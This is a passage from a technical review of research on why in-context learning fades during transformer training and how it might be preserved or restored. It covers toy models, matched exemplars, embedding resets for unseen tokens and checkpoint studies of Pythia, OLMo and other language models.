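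If the faded networks were faster than the fresh one but no faster than the network with ICL blocked, the advantage would come from CIWL. If they were faster than both, something specific to their earlier ICL would have survived. The clamped experiments make the first outcome quite plausible, because a second half from a network that had never shown ICL was enough to start ICL.

Some test characters should be absent from all training. Singh and colleagues trained on 12,800 of the 12,984 classes in their augmented set, which leaves 184 available, although these are rotated or flipped versions of characters that may also appear in training. The experiment should also track the CIWL score to show whether ICL returns alongside the stored associations or only after training on the new data has erased them.

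After ICL has returned, training could resume on ordinary bursty data. These data favored CIWL the first time, so ICL would probably fade again unless the retraining had changed more than the first layer's attention. If it did fade, a lasting recovery would require different training data as well as a repaired circuit.

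## Training data that keep in-context learning in place

On ordinary bursty data, CIWL, the hybrid strategy, eventually replaces ICL. In 2025, Singh and colleagues used a mathematical model of how the two strategies interact to help find a small change to the data that makes ICL last instead. The model also suggests that this change preserves ICL in a network that still has it but may not restore it in one that has lost it.

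### A model of two strategies with shared parts

The model extends the toy model of 2024, in which three vectors all had to be right before any of them was useful. Singh and colleagues added a fourth vector and a second strategy. Gradient descent adjusts **a**, **b**, **c** and **d** to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=\left(\|a^*\otimes b^*\otimes c^*-a\otimes b\otimes c\|^2+\mu\right)\|d^*\otimes b^*\otimes c^*-d\otimes b\otimes c\|^2+\alpha\,\|a\otimes d\|^2 .$$

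Stars mark correct values. The symbol ⊗ means the table of all products of one entry from each vector, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries in such a table.

Both ICL and CIWL need the second layer's matching and copying, which the vectors **b** and **c** represent. In the first layer, ICL needs attention from a label to the preceding drawing (**a**), while CIWL needs attention from a label to itself (**d**).

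The loss multiplies the two errors because either strategy can solve bursty sequences alone. Without the constant μ, the product would be zero whenever either error was zero. μ adds a small error that remains even when ICL is perfect, so only CIWL can bring the product to zero. The last term, scaled by α, represents the competition for the first layer by penalizing a network for having both **a** and **d**.

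In the published simulation, **a**, **b** and **c** had 20 entries each, **d** had 160, and μ and α were both 0.1. Longer vectors learned more slowly because the team averaged the errors over all entries, so each entry of **d** got roughly an eighth of the gradient that an entry of **a** got. ICL therefore developed first and was nearly complete after about 5,000 iterations. Then **d** caught up, and the competition term drove **a** back to zero. Most of the 12 runs from random starting points followed this course, but some never left the initial plateau.

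Singh and colleagues put the competition, the sharing and CIWL's final advantage into the simulation's loss by hand, so it is not very surprising that ICL rises and falls there. The simulation's CIWL error also rose briefly just as ICL was forming. This is more persuasive, because they had not planned it and then found a similar bump when they rechecked the real transformer's loss on the CIWL test. They suspect that the competition term causes the bump in the simulation, but they don't fully understand it.

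When the researchers set μ to zero and reran the simulation, ICL formed first and stayed. The model therefore predicts that the faster strategy will last if it eventually performs at least as well as the other. ICL was already the faster strategy on bursty data, so the researchers looked for data that would also remove its final disadvantage.

### Context drawings identical to the query

ICL has to match the query with a context drawing that varies, while CIWL matches it with an unchanging label. To remove this difference, the team made the relevant context drawing an exact copy of the query. Each class still had 20 drawings, so CIWL had as much to store as before.

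With these "matched exemplars", ICL did not fade in the two-layer network. The flip score rose to 1 and stayed there until training ended, so the network followed the context even when it contradicted the trained labels. The team also tried the 12-layer design from 2023, with all three relevant context drawings identical to the query, and its flip score showed no sign of falling. This second result is weaker evidence because ICL had not fully faded in the comparison run either.

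The experiment supports the 2023 conjecture that ICL is at a disadvantage because matching is imprecise. The evidence isn't conclusive, since identical drawings may also make ICL easier to learn in the first place.

Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling*, found evidence for this second effect. They trained a GPT-2 model from scratch on image-label sequences, 90 percent of them bursty, and tested ICL on classes absent from training. With Omniglot, putting copies of the query into the context strengthened ICL and reduced its fading. A single copy was enough for ICL to emerge. On three collections of photographs and textures, burstiness alone produced no ICL, but adding copies produced strong ICL.

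Their explanation is that the two halves of the induction circuit normally depend on each other to develop. An exact copy makes matching almost trivial, which gives the first-layer heads something to learn from early in training. Consistent with this, attention to the preceding image developed in the model trained with copies but not in the one trained without them.

This benefit probably matters less for a network that has lost ICL. In the two-layer network, the second layer can still match after the fade, so it doesn't have to relearn matching before the first layer can learn its part.

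*The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) reports that repetition within the context always sped up learning on the training data but could also cause overfitting. With a lot of repetition, test accuracy began to improve only late in training, apparently because sequences without repetition had so little weight in the training loss. A network that trains only on matched exemplars might similarly become good at recognizing identical drawings but less good at recognizing the same character drawn by someone else.

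Language models show a related trade-off during fine-tuning. Malu, Malu and colleagues (*Contrast Matters*, 2026) fine-tuned four open models on translation and other tasks, with up to five solved examples in each prompt. When the researchers picked the examples at random, the models' ability to use a relevant example declined steadily. Given a closely related example, these models did worse than models fine-tuned with no examples. Choosing examples similar to the target preserved in-context learning, but the models then learned less of the task in their weights and were more likely to copy answers from irrelevant examples.

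Fine-tuning worked best with a mix of prompts that had only random examples, only similar examples, or one similar example among random ones. The last kind forces a model to identify which example is relevant. Singh and colleagues' matched sequences do this too, because the context always includes a drawing and label from another class. The fine-tuning results again concern prevention, since the models started with ICL and the mixture kept them from losing it.

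### Would the same data bring ICL back?

No published experiment appears to have introduced matched exemplars after ICL had faded. The late CIWL checkpoints that failed to develop ICL were training on ordinary bursty data, which favor CIWL anyway.

A simplified version of the mathematical model gives a reason for doubt. It is an illustration and does not come from the paper. The second layer works both before and after the fade, so let *b* = *c* = 1. Let *a* and *d* be single numbers whose correct values are also 1. The loss is then

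$$L=\left[(1-a)^2+\mu\right](1-d)^2+\alpha a^2d^2,$$

and gradient descent changes the two numbers at the rates

$$\frac{da}{dt}=2(1-a)(1-d)^2-2\alpha a d^2,\qquad \frac{dd}{dt}=2\left[(1-a)^2+\mu\right](1-d)-2\alpha a^2 d .$$

A network that relies only on ICL has *a* = 1 and *d* = 0. Its loss is μ, and *d* grows at the rate 2μ. If μ is zero, *d* stays at 0, and small disturbances die out.

A network that has lost ICL has *a* = 0 and *d* = 1. Its loss is zero, and neither number changes for any value of μ. The data raise *a* only through a term containing (1 − *d*)², which CIWL has reduced to zero. If something else raised *a* slightly, the competition term would lower it again.

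The table shows where training ends for α = 0.1.

| μ | Starting with ICL (*a* = 1, *d* = 0) | Starting with CIWL (*a* = 0, *d* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | *a* = 1, *d* = 0 | *a* = 0, *d* = 1 |
| 0.05 | *a* ≈ 0.97, *d* ≈ 0.35 | *a* = 0, *d* = 1 |
| 0.1 | *a* = 0, *d* = 1 | *a* = 0, *d* = 1 |

In the middle row, ICL can persist despite a small disadvantage. At this strength of competition, CIWL replaces ICL completely only if μ is above about 0.076. Below that, *d* starts to grow but stops partway.

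Suppose a network loses ICL on ordinary bursty data (μ = 0.1), and researchers then switch to matched exemplars (μ = 0). The network moves from the bottom row to the top row but stays in the right-hand column, so data that preserve ICL do not necessarily restore it after it has faded.

Switching the data earlier could work. With μ = 0, exchanging *a* and *d* leaves the loss unchanged, so training strengthens whichever is larger at the expense of the other. Matched exemplars would therefore reverse a fade that is still under way if *a* is larger than *d*. In a real network, a flip score of about 0.5 is probably the nearest sign of the turning point, where *a* equals *d*. Researchers could test the prediction by switching the data at several checkpoints before and after that point.

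A theorem in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) describes a similar obstacle in a more detailed model of a transformer. In this model, the learned weights lie mostly along four directions, three of which serve ICL and one IWL. Once the IWL direction has grown, the gradient that would build ICL shrinks on the data that IWL already handles. ICL can still form from rare items that the network has not stored, but it forms later than it would if all the data consisted of such items. The theorem concerns the first appearance of ICL, but a network that has lost ICL should face the same obstacle, because the gradient depends only on the current weights and data.

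Real networks are more complicated than either model. CIWL never makes the error exactly zero, and the Adam optimizer enlarges small gradients, so a weak but consistent push towards ICL might eventually have an effect. The scalar model gives a reason to expect failure, but it can't replace the experiment.

It also suggests that, to revive ICL, the data would have to make stored labels worse than the context. If the data leave CIWL with an unavoidable error ν, (1 − *d*)² becomes (1 − *d*)² + ν, and *a* now grows at the rate 2ν at *a* = 0 and *d* = 1. If μ is zero, this mirrors the original fade, and ICL takes over completely once ν exceeds about 0.076. Preserving ICL requires less, since the data only have to make the context as good as stored labels.

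Training on changing labels could therefore bring ICL back, and training on fixed labels with matched exemplars could then keep it. This combination also appears to be untested.

### Labels that change and contexts that mislead

Ku, Griffiths and Chan (ICLR 2026) varied the error of both strategies directly. They compare ICL to an animal adjusting to its surroundings within its lifetime, and IWL to evolution over generations. Water fleas, for example, grow a protective helmet when they detect predators nearby. Such flexibility is useful if conditions change often and the animal can detect the change reliably. In a constant environment, a fixed trait can do the same job.

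The team turned these two conditions into settings for the training data. Environmental stability is how consistent the correct answers are from one training step to the next. Cue reliability is how accurately the context shows the current answer.

In their Omniglot task, every character has a label of 0 or 1, and one of the two context pairs shows the query's character. At each step, each label stays the same with probability γ and flips otherwise, and the team defined stability as 2γ − 1. A label in the context is correct with probability ρ. To measure which strategy a network preferred, they gave it contexts that conflicted with the current labels and computed

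$$S_{\text{ICL}}=\frac{E_{\text{IWL}}}{E_{\text{ICL}}+E_{\text{IWL}}},$$

where *E* is the network's error relative to the answer that each strategy would give. A score near 1 means that the network follows the context, and a score near 0 means that it follows its weights.

The final strategy depended on both stability and cue reliability. When stability was below 0.95, cue reliability mattered most, and reliable contexts led to ICL. As stability approached 1, most networks moved sharply towards IWL.

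A rough calculation shows why stored labels do badly even at a stability of 0.95, where a label has only a 2.5 percent chance of flipping at each step. With 128 sequences per step and queries spread evenly over 1,623 characters, a given character is the query about once every 13 steps. After 13 steps, its label differs from the old one about 24 percent of the time, so even a network that memorized every label after one example would often be wrong.

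Unreliable contexts limit ICL in the same way. If 5 percent of the context labels are wrong, a network that uses only the context cannot get its average loss below about 0.20, whereas a network that uses stored labels can approach zero loss if those labels never change. In the mathematical model, unreliable contexts raise μ and unstable labels raise ν.

With perfectly stable labels, Ku and colleagues saw ICL appear early and then give way to IWL, as in the earlier Omniglot experiments. But when the contexts were also perfectly reliable, the networks still strongly preferred ICL at the end of training. This seems to contradict the results of Singh and colleagues, whose bursty data also have fixed labels and perfectly reliable contexts.

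The difference may be due to training length. Ku and colleagues trained for 50,000 steps, or 6.4 million sequences, while ICL in the two-layer network lasted until about 20 million sequences. Their runs may have ended before ICL would have faded, though the counts are not directly comparable because their learning rate was ten times higher. Ku and colleagues themselves suggest that it takes little for a transformer to maintain ICL, or that IWL was too hard to learn.

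### The cheaper strategy comes first

Stability and reliability explain which strategy a network uses at the end of training, but not which appears first. Ku and colleagues attribute the order to how hard each strategy is to learn. They measured this difficulty as the total loss a network accumulates over a training run, which is low if the network improves quickly. They used data with constantly changing answers and perfect contexts for ICL, and data with fixed answers and uninformative contexts for IWL.

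On Omniglot, ICL was much easier to learn than IWL because one matching procedure works for all 1,623 characters. The team then made IWL easier to learn by reducing the number of characters to 100. The number of sequences needed to see each of *N* characters several times grows roughly as *N* ln *N*, so the smaller set needs about 1/26 as many sequences.

This reversed the order for networks trained on 100 characters, which began with IWL and later switched to ICL. Under the same conditions, networks trained on all 1,623 characters preferred ICL throughout.

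The team found the same order in a regression task with the usual number of examples. The network saw ten points from a sine curve and had to predict another point on it. Each curve has the form *A* sin(*x* + φ), and its height *A* and phase φ drift during training according to

$$\theta_t=\alpha\theta_{t-1}+(1-\alpha)\tilde\theta_t,$$

where θ contains the height and phase, α is now the stability, and the last term contains freshly drawn values. At α = 0.8, the networks first relied on their weights and only later learned to use the points in the context, especially when those points contained little noise.

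Ku and colleagues explain that storing one approximate curve is easy, while fitting a curve to points within a single pass through the network is hard. The way they generated the curves probably helped too, because averaging old and new values makes the curves more alike as well as slower to change. In the long run, averaging multiplies the variance of the phase by (1 − α)/(1 + α), which is one ninth at α = 0.8, so one average curve is already a fair guess. More stability in this task therefore also means less varied training data, and the experiment can't fully separate the two. The Omniglot task doesn't have this problem, because labels that flip less often are still evenly divided between 0 and 1.

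In both tasks, the stored answers had a persistent error that the context could correct. The scalar model requires such an error for ICL to return, although neither switch to ICL was a restoration.

In their conference slides, Ku and colleagues ask whether early ICL might help a network learn IWL later, much as flexible behavior can guide evolution. Singh and colleagues' results give this idea little support. When they blocked ICL in a two-layer network, CIWL still developed on nearly its usual schedule.

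Bratulić and colleagues made stored labels unreliable in another way. In a fifth of all sequences, they replaced the query's correct label with another class's label. If the sequence was bursty, they also changed the matching context labels, so the context still gave the right answer when the weights did not. Networks trained on 200 to 600 classes learned ICL from this data, though they had shown none on ordinary bursty data.

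### Does the unused strategy keep learning?

Chan, Chen and colleagues' 2024 gating theory, in which one predictor uses the context and another uses stored labels, predicts this result. If the same random label appears in the context and as the correct answer, the context predictor can reach zero error but the stored-label predictor cannot, so the gate should favor ICL.

Noise in the inputs had a similar effect in their experiments on artificial data. With moderate noise, ICL faded as the training set grew. When they doubled the noise, stored labels became less reliable and ICL lasted.

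The gating theory matches Singh and colleagues' model on which strategy should win, but it has different implications for restoration. In the gating theory, each predictor trains on its own error whether or not the gate is using it, so the context predictor would stay intact after ICL disappeared from the network's answers, and new data would only have to move the gate. In Singh and colleagues' model, a successful CIWL strategy removes the gradient that maintains **a**, and competition then erases **a**.

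The checkpoint swaps favor the second picture for the two-layer network, whose first layer no longer performs its part of ICL after the fade. The gating theory may better describe networks that keep the strategies in separate places, such as Bernstein and colleagues' regression networks, where deleting part of an MLP restored some ICL.

Even a gate might be slow to switch back. In the theory, the best gate in hindsight compares the two predictors' total errors over all past examples of an input. Suppose a gate works this way, and the stored predictor's error has been 0.1 lower on each of 1,000 examples. If new data make the context predictor's error 0.1 lower, the gate needs another 1,000 examples before it switches. The longer the network had relied on stored labels, the longer retraining would then take, even though the network had kept its ability to learn in context.

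### An architecture that separates the two strategies

In *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed the network as well as the training. They observed that transformers with strong IWL represented drawings of different characters in distinct groups, while those with strong ICL separated drawings of the same character by their labels in the context. Few networks did both well. They concluded that the two kinds of information interfere when they share one representation, though their evidence is correlational.

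Their design, CoQE, processes the query and the context separately. An image network encodes each drawing without seeing the context. The model also stores one vector for every label and scores each label by comparing its vector with the encoded query, which provides IWL. To provide ICL, a transformer uses the examples in the context to compute new vectors for the labels that appear there, and these replace the stored ones. For example, if the labels 0 and 1 appear beside unfamiliar characters, the transformer can compute suitable vectors for those labels.

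Training combines two losses, one for the scores with the substituted vectors and one for the scores with only the stored vectors. Training therefore keeps updating the stored vectors even when the context would be enough. This alone did not preserve ICL. Because the training labels are fixed, the transformer could achieve a low loss by reproducing the stored vectors regardless of the context. To discourage this, the team added random noise to the scores from the substituted vectors and increased the noise's variance during training.

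| Noise setting | ICL accuracy | IWL accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1% | 99.6% |
| 3 | 81.9% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 91.2% | 89.3% |
| 9 | 86.0% | 72.6% |

Chance is 50 percent on the ICL test, so ICL was almost absent without noise. The separate pathways may allow both strategies, but the noise kept ICL from fading. The noise also lowered IWL accuracy, so some of the trade-off remains.

In the training curves, ICL rose quickly, declined slightly between 10,000 and 30,000 steps, and then improved steadily until the runs ended at 100,000. This is a partial return within a single run, but it did not happen spontaneously under constant conditions, because the noise was growing throughout. The network also never came close to losing ICL.

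CoQE combined the two abilities better than standard transformers across a range of settings. In the same comparison, L2 regularization did worse than a standard transformer. This doesn't contradict the 2023 result, because the benefit of a weight penalty appeared there over millions of steps. On classes made from language-model token embeddings, CoQE's ICL accuracy ranged from 65 to 80 percent, while the standard transformer's stayed at chance.

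The design requires a clear division between context and query, and its theory covers only single-value answers. The design also has to be in place while the network learns. Adding it to a few-shot network that has already lost ICL would require training a new context encoder, and any ICL that followed could come entirely from that encoder.

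## Bringing back the use of context for unfamiliar words in language models

Researchers have retrained a language model to use context for words it has never seen, an ability that other language models have early in training and then lose. This ability is narrower than the ICL that fades in the few-shot task, and it may fade for a different reason.

The sentence "the gluck is wug" contains two invented words, but a reader can tell from their positions that "gluck" is a noun and "wug" an adjective. Anand, Lepori and colleagues use this example in *Dual Process Learning* and call the corresponding ability of a model structural ICL. By their definition, a model has this ability if it can still do the task after they replace the learned embedding of one or more words with a random one, which removes everything the model has stored about those words. They call ICL that works with the learned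 embeddings conditional ICL, whether or not it also works with random ones.

The Omniglot experiments measured conditional ICL. The image network produced a familiar kind of embedding even for characters held out of training. But a language model's vocabulary can contain tokens that rarely appeared in its training text. Some otherwise capable models reply bizarrely when a user just asks them to repeat such a token.

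### How the ability fades

The team looked for structural ICL in the MultiBERTs, a set of language models trained to fill in missing words, with published checkpoints from throughout training. At each checkpoint, they used ordinary sentences to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts whether a word is a noun or an adjective from the model's internal representation of it. They then tested the probe on sentences like "The dog is happy", with random embeddings in place of "dog" and "happy".

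The probe's accuracy on random embeddings at layer 7, where it did best on real text, rose early in training and fell to chance by the end. Other middle layers showed the same rise and fall, while the earliest and latest layers stayed near chance throughout. These results are averages over three training runs.

A probe can fail to detect information that is still there. Late in training, the embeddings of real words encode their part of speech, so a probe trained on real words can rely on the embeddings instead of information the model derives from context. Probes trained on random embeddings would show whether the contextual information was gone.

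Because Pythia-1.4B generates text, the team could test it without probes. They gave the model's checkpoints syllogisms of the form "All X are Y. All Y are Z. Therefore, all X are" and compared the probabilities of Z, the correct answer, and Y. When X, Y and Z were letters of the alphabet, accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent over training. When an unseen token replaced X, accuracy rose briefly and then fell below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

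A score below chance means the model prefers Y. An induction circuit would make this error, because Y followed "X are" earlier in the text. Late Pythia checkpoints may therefore still use the context by matching the unseen token with its earlier occurrence and copying what came next, and fail only to connect the two premises. The team did not examine which heads were responsible, so this is only one possible explanation.

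A small six-layer network trained on an artificial language of 10,000 nouns and adjectives provides better evidence about the cause. Given "dog is happy" and the query "dog", it had to output "happy dog dog". For the query "happy", the answer was "happy happy happy". The word order could also be "is happy dog", so the network had to know or infer which word was the noun. A tenth of the words could be either a noun or an adjective, which limited pure memorization to 95 percent accuracy.

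Structural ICL again appeared quickly and then vanished, while conditional ICL persisted unless word frequencies were very uneven. Structural ICL vanished even when half of the words were ambiguous. The network still used context for known words in that setting, including those whose fixed part of speech it could have memorized. Unlike on Omniglot, then, memorized answers can't have displaced the use of context. More likely, the circuit that uses context came to depend on the embeddings it had trained with.

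The changes in the embeddings fit this explanation. After ordinary training, nouns and adjectives formed separate clusters, far from their initial random vectors. Structural ICL disappeared just as a probe became able to distinguish nouns from adjectives by their embeddings alone. An unseen word still has a random embedding, which by then is unlike anything the later layers usually process.

When word frequencies were very uneven, the loss extended to real words. At a Zipf exponent of 1.5, the network failed on the rarest words, but its overall accuracy stayed high because those words seldom came up. If all 10,000 words shared one ranking, the most common would make up 39 percent of draws and the rarest about one in 2.6 million.

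### Resetting the embeddings during training

Anand and colleagues tried to preserve structural ICL by preventing the network from relying on its embeddings. They used active forgetting, which other researchers had developed to make models easier to extend to new languages. This method trains the network normally but resets the whole embedding matrix to new random values every *k* steps, leaving the other weights unchanged. After each reset, the network has no stored information about individual words, so it does best with a procedure that works for arbitrary vectors.

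With *k* = 1,000, accuracy on unseen words became nearly perfect for every word distribution the team tried. At a Zipf exponent of 1.5, the network took almost 60,000 steps to rely more on context than on memory for common words, probably because it could quickly memorize them again after each reset.

Resetting the embeddings throughout training prevents the network from storing anything in them for long. Temporary forgetting instead resets them every *k* steps for only the first *N* steps, with *N* much larger than *k*, and then training continues as usual. With well-chosen values of *k* and *N*, the network used stored parts of speech for common words and context for rare and unseen ones. A larger *N* made the network rely more on context. With a small *N*, structural ICL only sometimes persisted.

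The team repeated these experiments with a four-layer transformer on a version of the few-shot classification task. As in the 2022 task, the context contained eight pairs and most or all sequences were bursty. But the 1,600 items were tokens with learned embeddings instead of drawings, so the team could replace the embeddings with random ones. Each token also had a small chance, such as 5 percent, of appearing with a label other than its usual one.

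| Training | ICL with unseen tokens | Use of stored labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Appeared, then fell abruptly | Varied with the skew of the data |
| Active forgetting, *k* = 500 | Persisted | None |
| Temporary forgetting, *k* = 1,000 and *N* = 8,000 | Persisted | About 90 percent for common tokens |

Conditional ICL persisted under ordinary training here, although it fades on Omniglot. It may have persisted because the occasional label changes make stored labels less reliable. The runs may also have been too short for it to fade.

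A weight penalty preserved ICL in the 2023 experiments, but it did not preserve structural ICL. In the artificial language with a Zipf exponent of 1.5, raising weight decay from 0.01 to 0.1 had little or no effect on the failure. This would be expected if the circuit depends on familiar embeddings, because a penalty can weaken stored associations but doesn't train the network on unfamiliar vectors.

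*Dual Process Learning* shows that active forgetting prevents the loss of structural in-context learning, though its conclusion describes this as recovery. The resets began at the start of training, before any network had lost the ability. Starting them only after the ability had faded would have tested recovery.

### Why unseen words are hard to output

In the artificial language, the network has to output unseen words as well as recognize them. Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) found in *To See the Unseen* that outputting them is a separate difficulty.

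Researchers trained ten-layer transformers on logic puzzles. Each puzzle gave some facts and rules, such as "A" and "If A then B", and asked whether a certain symbol was true. The network had to write out its reasoning and therefore repeat the symbols. The vocabulary included 100 symbols that never occurred in training. When a puzzle contained one of them, the standard network often ignored it or wrote a familiar symbol in its place.

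Part of the reason is that a network learns during training never to output a token that never occurs. In addition, the unseen tokens become hard to tell apart. These networks use the same vector to represent a token in the input and to compute its score in the output. Let *W_i* and *W_j* be the vectors of two tokens that never occur. Lazić and colleagues proved that after one step of gradient descent with an L2 penalty, the new vectors satisfy

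$$\|W_i'-W_j'\|\le\left(1-\eta\lambda+\eta r^2p\right)\|W_i-W_j\|.$$

Here η is the learning rate, λ is the strength of the penalty, *r* is the maximum length of the network's final internal vector, and *p* is the highest probability the network gives to either token on any training example. As the network learns not to output these tokens, *p* approaches zero. Once *r*²*p* is smaller than λ, every step moves the two vectors closer together.

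The kind of penalty that preserves ICL on Omniglot can make unseen tokens harder to distinguish. But with the AdamW optimizer, the vectors of unseen tokens came to point in nearly the same direction even without a penalty. A likely reason is that the network lowers the scores of all these tokens on the same examples, which pushes their vectors in similar directions.

Resetting the embeddings helps because fresh random vectors are easy to tell apart. But the effect of temporary forgetting did not last in the standard network. When the team reset the embeddings every 100 steps for the first 10,000 of 50,000 steps, performance on unseen symbols collapsed once the resets stopped. Resetting every 1,000 steps did not solve the problem either.

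When the team added copy attention, temporary forgetting worked with all but the smallest training vocabulary, which had 150 symbols. Copy attention is a set of extra heads that add the embedding of whichever input token they attend to almost directly to the output. The vectors of unseen symbols still became similar after the resets ended, but these heads apparently attended sharply enough to distinguish them.

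Copy attention without resets led in-context learning to fade again. Networks trained on 600, 2,400 or 9,600 symbols all learned early on to handle puzzles with one unseen symbol, but only the network trained on 9,600 kept this ability. On Omniglot, more classes also made in-context learning last longer.

### Fine-tuning GPT-2 with random embeddings

Anand and colleagues also gave structural ICL to a model that had already finished its original training. Their method, probabilistic temporary forgetting, repeats four steps:

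1. Take a batch of ordinary text, in this case sentences from Wikipedia.
2. Give about 10 percent of the tokens random embeddings.
3. Train the model to predict the next token as usual, and update the weights.
4. Restore the original embedding matrix.

The model constantly has to deal with a few unfamiliar words but keeps what it has stored in the embeddings of real words. The last step confines all lasting changes to the other weights.

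Fine-tuning GPT-2 large with random embeddings for 2,000 steps raised its accuracy on syllogisms with an unseen token in place of X from 0.02 to 0.927. Its accuracy with ordinary letters went from 0.933 to 0.923. After fine-tuning on the same text without random embeddings, accuracy on unseen tokens was still well below chance.

It is unclear whether this is restoration. The team measured the fade in the MultiBERTs, Pythia-1.4B and small networks, but they report no results from earlier checkpoints of GPT-2, so it may have had structural ICL and lost it, as Pythia did, or never had it. The team also did not compare GPT-2 with a model learning the ability for the first time.

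Pythia-1.4B would suit a relearning test better than GPT-2 because its earlier checkpoints are public. A control would be harder to find, since it would have to be a model that is equally capable but never had structural ICL.

During the 2,000 steps of fine-tuning, GPT-2 probably learned to apply syllogistic reasoning to an unfamiliar vector, rather than learning the reasoning itself. The fine-tuning text was ordinary prose, and the model could already solve most syllogisms with letters. This result fits the explanation that the circuit is present but depends on trained embeddings.

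Restoring ICL in the two-layer Omniglot network probably requires a different method, because its first layer stops contributing to ICL even when the drawings are familiar.

Poor embeddings can also slow retraining. Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, has 99 tokens that its developers left unused. In the smallest model, Lazić and colleagues found that the embeddings of these tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.78, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction. For ordinary tokens, the average was 0.09. They then fine-tuned this model on logic puzzles. It reached about 90 percent accuracy in under 500 steps when the symbols were letters or adjectives, but needed about 5,000 steps with the unused tokens. Slow recovery of in-context learning could therefore be due to a model's embeddings rather than a missing circuit.

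### Whether language models lose in-context learning in general

Ordinary ICL does not follow the same course as structural ICL. Yin and Steinhardt saw few-shot accuracy keep rising in Pythia models, including a version of the 1.4-billion-parameter model that got worse at syllogisms with unseen tokens.

The MultiBERTs shifted from context towards stored knowledge. The team tested them on sentences like "The happy is dog", where a word's position conflicts with its usual part of speech. The probes' answers increasingly followed the usual part of speech as training went on. The team also compared layer 7, which can use context, with the raw embeddings, which can't. Layer 7's advantage on normal sentences shrank, faster for common words than for rare ones.

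A smaller advantage doesn't prove that the ability to use context has declined. Once the embeddings alone identify the part of speech almost perfectly, context can add little. Information about names, phrase boundaries and grammatical relations also became readable from earlier layers as training continued. The models may use context less for familiar words because it is less necessary.

The heads that perform ICL can also change while the ability remains. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) tracked induction heads in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which uses only 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters at a time. Xu measured how much attention each head gave to B in random text where A was followed by B once and then appeared again.

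| Model | Induction heads present after | Total training tokens | Overlap between early and final heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | About 6 billion tokens | 300 billion | 0.33 |
| OLMo 1B | About 10 billion | 3 trillion | 0.33 |
| OLMoE | 20 billion or earlier | 5 trillion | 0.29 |

The overlap is the number of heads that passed the test both early and at the end, divided by the number that passed at either time. In OLMo, it was low only because new heads passed by the end. In Pythia and OLMoE, strong early heads also lost the induction pattern. The two strongest early heads in OLMoE initially attended to B more than 150 times as much as a uniform baseline, but at most three times as much by the end.

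Some of these heads became attention sinks, which give most of their attention to the first token regardless of the text. When Xu deleted three such heads in Pythia, induction accuracy fell by 10 percentage points at the early checkpoint but did not fall at the end of training. Other heads began to attend to the earlier A instead of B. Deleting one of these in OLMoE still reduced accuracy, because finding the earlier A is a step towards copying what followed it. Anyone trying to repair ICL by editing particular heads would therefore have to identify the relevant heads again at each checkpoint.

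Xu concludes that the induction ability is stable and only the heads change, but the accuracy figures cast some doubt on this. Deleting the early heads lowered accuracy by about 10 points in both Pythia and OLMoE, so accuracy must have been at least 10 percent at that time. By the end of training it was about 4 to 5 percent. Both models seem to have got worse at completing repeated random text. Such text is very different from natural language, so this may be another loss limited to unfamiliar input. The results for each model also come from a single training run.

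The newest evidence comes from larger models trained for longer. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) followed OLMo3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and Apertus models with 8 and 70 billion. These models were trained on 9 to 90 times as much text as a standard rule for compute-efficient training recommends.

One test, like Wei and colleagues' test of PaLM, swapped the labels of the 24 to 100 examples in the prompt. Accuracy rose and fell repeatedly, even after trillions of training tokens, rather than simply rising and then fading. Few-shot accuracy on ten common datasets with the correct labels stayed stable. On one set of film reviews, small models consistently kept to the normal labels, while large ones often followed the examples.

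Wen and colleagues call these swings mode-hopping. The most dramatic case involved addition and subtraction problems whose answers happened to be 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by one whose answer broke the series. OLMo3-32B solved 81 percent of these final problems after 2.17 trillion tokens, none after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7 percent after 2.21 trillion.

The ability returned spontaneously and very quickly. The 20 billion tokens between checkpoints are less than 1 percent of what the model had already processed. It seems much more plausible that another strategy temporarily outweighed the ability than that the model lost it and rebuilt it to the same level in so little training.

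The example doesn't show ICL returning. The wrong strategy, continuing the series, also takes its answer from the context, and the model can do the arithmetic without any examples. The swapped-label test is more relevant because its examples contradict associations the model has stored.

The underlying probabilities also swing, so the swings are not just an effect of scoring answers as right or wrong. One further training step barely changed those probabilities, which rules out jitter from step to step but not a slower drift. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings without removing them. Wen and colleagues suspect that general and shallow circuits compete for limited capacity and that recent training text determines which ones dominate, but they did not locate the circuits.

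The swings in the models' swapped-label scores seem to depend on the task. If the models were gaining and losing ICL as a whole, their scores on different datasets should rise and fall together. Across checkpoints, the correlation was only 0.43 between two sets of film reviews and close to zero between sentiment and topic classification.

The team continued training OLMo3-32B from an intermediate checkpoint on different selections of its original data. With randomly chosen text, the model's score on the arithmetic test kept swinging. When the team selected text because it had favored either doing the arithmetic or continuing the series, the score settled toward that strategy. This was a preliminary experiment on one test, but it suggests that the choice of data can stabilize a strategy in a large model too.

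*How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge* (2025) reports that models trained on artificial biographies learned to use both stored facts and context well when documents repeated information, facts were sometimes inconsistent, and some facts were much more common than others. Inconsistent facts make stored answers less reliable, much as changing labels did on Omniglot. The paper also reports that the same training dynamics occur in real language models.

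## Explanations in which no separate circuit is lost

Asking whether ICL remains in the network after it fades makes most sense if ICL is a separate part, such as an induction circuit, that training can keep or remove. Several researchers have explained the fade without assuming such a part. They worked mostly with linear regression, where the ideal forms of ICL and memorization can each be written in one line of mathematics.

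### Two ideal predictors

Before training, the experimenters draw a pool of task vectors *β* from a Gaussian distribution. For each training sequence, they pick one task from the pool and generate *L* inputs *x_i* with outputs *y_i* = *β*·*x_i* plus noise. The network must predict the output for one more input without being given *β*.

The lowest possible training loss comes from recalling the pool. The memorizing predictor checks how well each task *β_t* in the pool fits the context and averages the tasks accordingly:

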